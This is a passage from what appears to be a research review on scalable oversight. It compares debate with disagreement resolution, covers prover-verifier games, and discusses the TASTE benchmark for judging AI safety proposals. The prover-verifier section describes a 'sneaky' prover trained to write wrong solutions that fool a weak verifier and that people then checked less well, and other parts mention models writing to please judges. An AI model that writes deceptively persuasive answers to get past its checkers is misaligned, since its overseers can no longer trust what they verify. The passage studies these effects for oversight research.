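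Some of the 13-point difference between debate and disagreement resolution could also come from the easier format of disagreement resolution. In debate, the judge read a transcript of up to five rounds of argument, while in disagreement resolution the advisers gave their reasons as short numbered lists. The high rate of agreement between the advisers probably explains more of the difference.

In training without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the model to write its solution in a standard format of numbered steps within a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics. This result is evidence against requiring a format from the model in training, but it doesn't test having someone else standardize the solutions, because the model still chose every word and could write to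 please the judge.

A separate model could instead turn each side's argument into a record with fixed fields, as Zhao and colleagues did with ordinary answers. This would remove capital letters and confident phrasing, but an invented quotation would stay in the record unless someone checked it against the source.

### Making correct answers easier to check

Another approach is to train models to present their work in ways that help a weaker judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded for writing solutions that the verifier accepts. These must be correct when the prover plays a "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trains on the new solutions,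 including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats.

Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People with limited time, who had no part in the training, also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. They got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure also produced more deceptive writing. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder for people to follow.

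This supports improving presentation rather than ignoring it. A grader that treated every difference in wording as irrelevant would give the prover no reason to write out a step that exposes a mistake. Presentation helps if it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, and a judge's preference for an answer doesn't show that it does. For example, the code in Wen and colleagues' study won approval but was harder to check.

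The method depends on an answer key, because the verifier learns from labels that show which solutions are correct. Models trained this way might still write more clearly on questions without a key, but the math experiments don't test that.

### Research proposals without an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which have no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model passes a pair if it prefers the proposal that researcher scored higher.

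The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to chance (50%), including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts agree with the labels 77% of the time. They compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, often using a different person for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

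The proposals were presented in an unusually uniform way. A model expanded each one to 400–500 words, then compressed it to a standard format of 200–250 words. It did this ten times for each proposal, and another model picked the best version. The low scores therefore suggest that models find it hard to judge research even when all the texts are similarly polished. This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that judges often fail to recognize stronger ideas, although TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can also be wrong.

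Models were still sensitive to features that should not matter. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies it got only about a quarter of those 18 right if both figures come from the same runs.

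The models could also recognize novelty but failed to use it in their overall preferences. When Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal was more novel, the answers correlated with the experts' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences (−0.22 to 0.12). Asking about novelty separately might therefore give a better signal than asking for an overall verdict, much as separate accuracy scores helped in Wu and Aji's early test.

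Clear writing matters to expert judges as well. Of 129 disagreements between the researchers, 17% arose mainly because one of them had misread a proposal, and 6% because both found the text confusing. Removing differences in polish won't help if the resulting text is hard to understand.

Matching style can also change the content. In two comparisons separate from the 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues set model-written proposals against paraphrased human ones, and proposals from their full system against those from a plain model. They adjusted the prompts to make the two sides similar in style. Each comparison came out about even, but the researchers agreed only about half the time, so much of the result was probably noise. Baig and colleagues suspect that the style requirements also limited which ideas could appear, and may have given the model-written proposals an unfair advantage. Removing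 the proposals they thought had benefited did not change the result.
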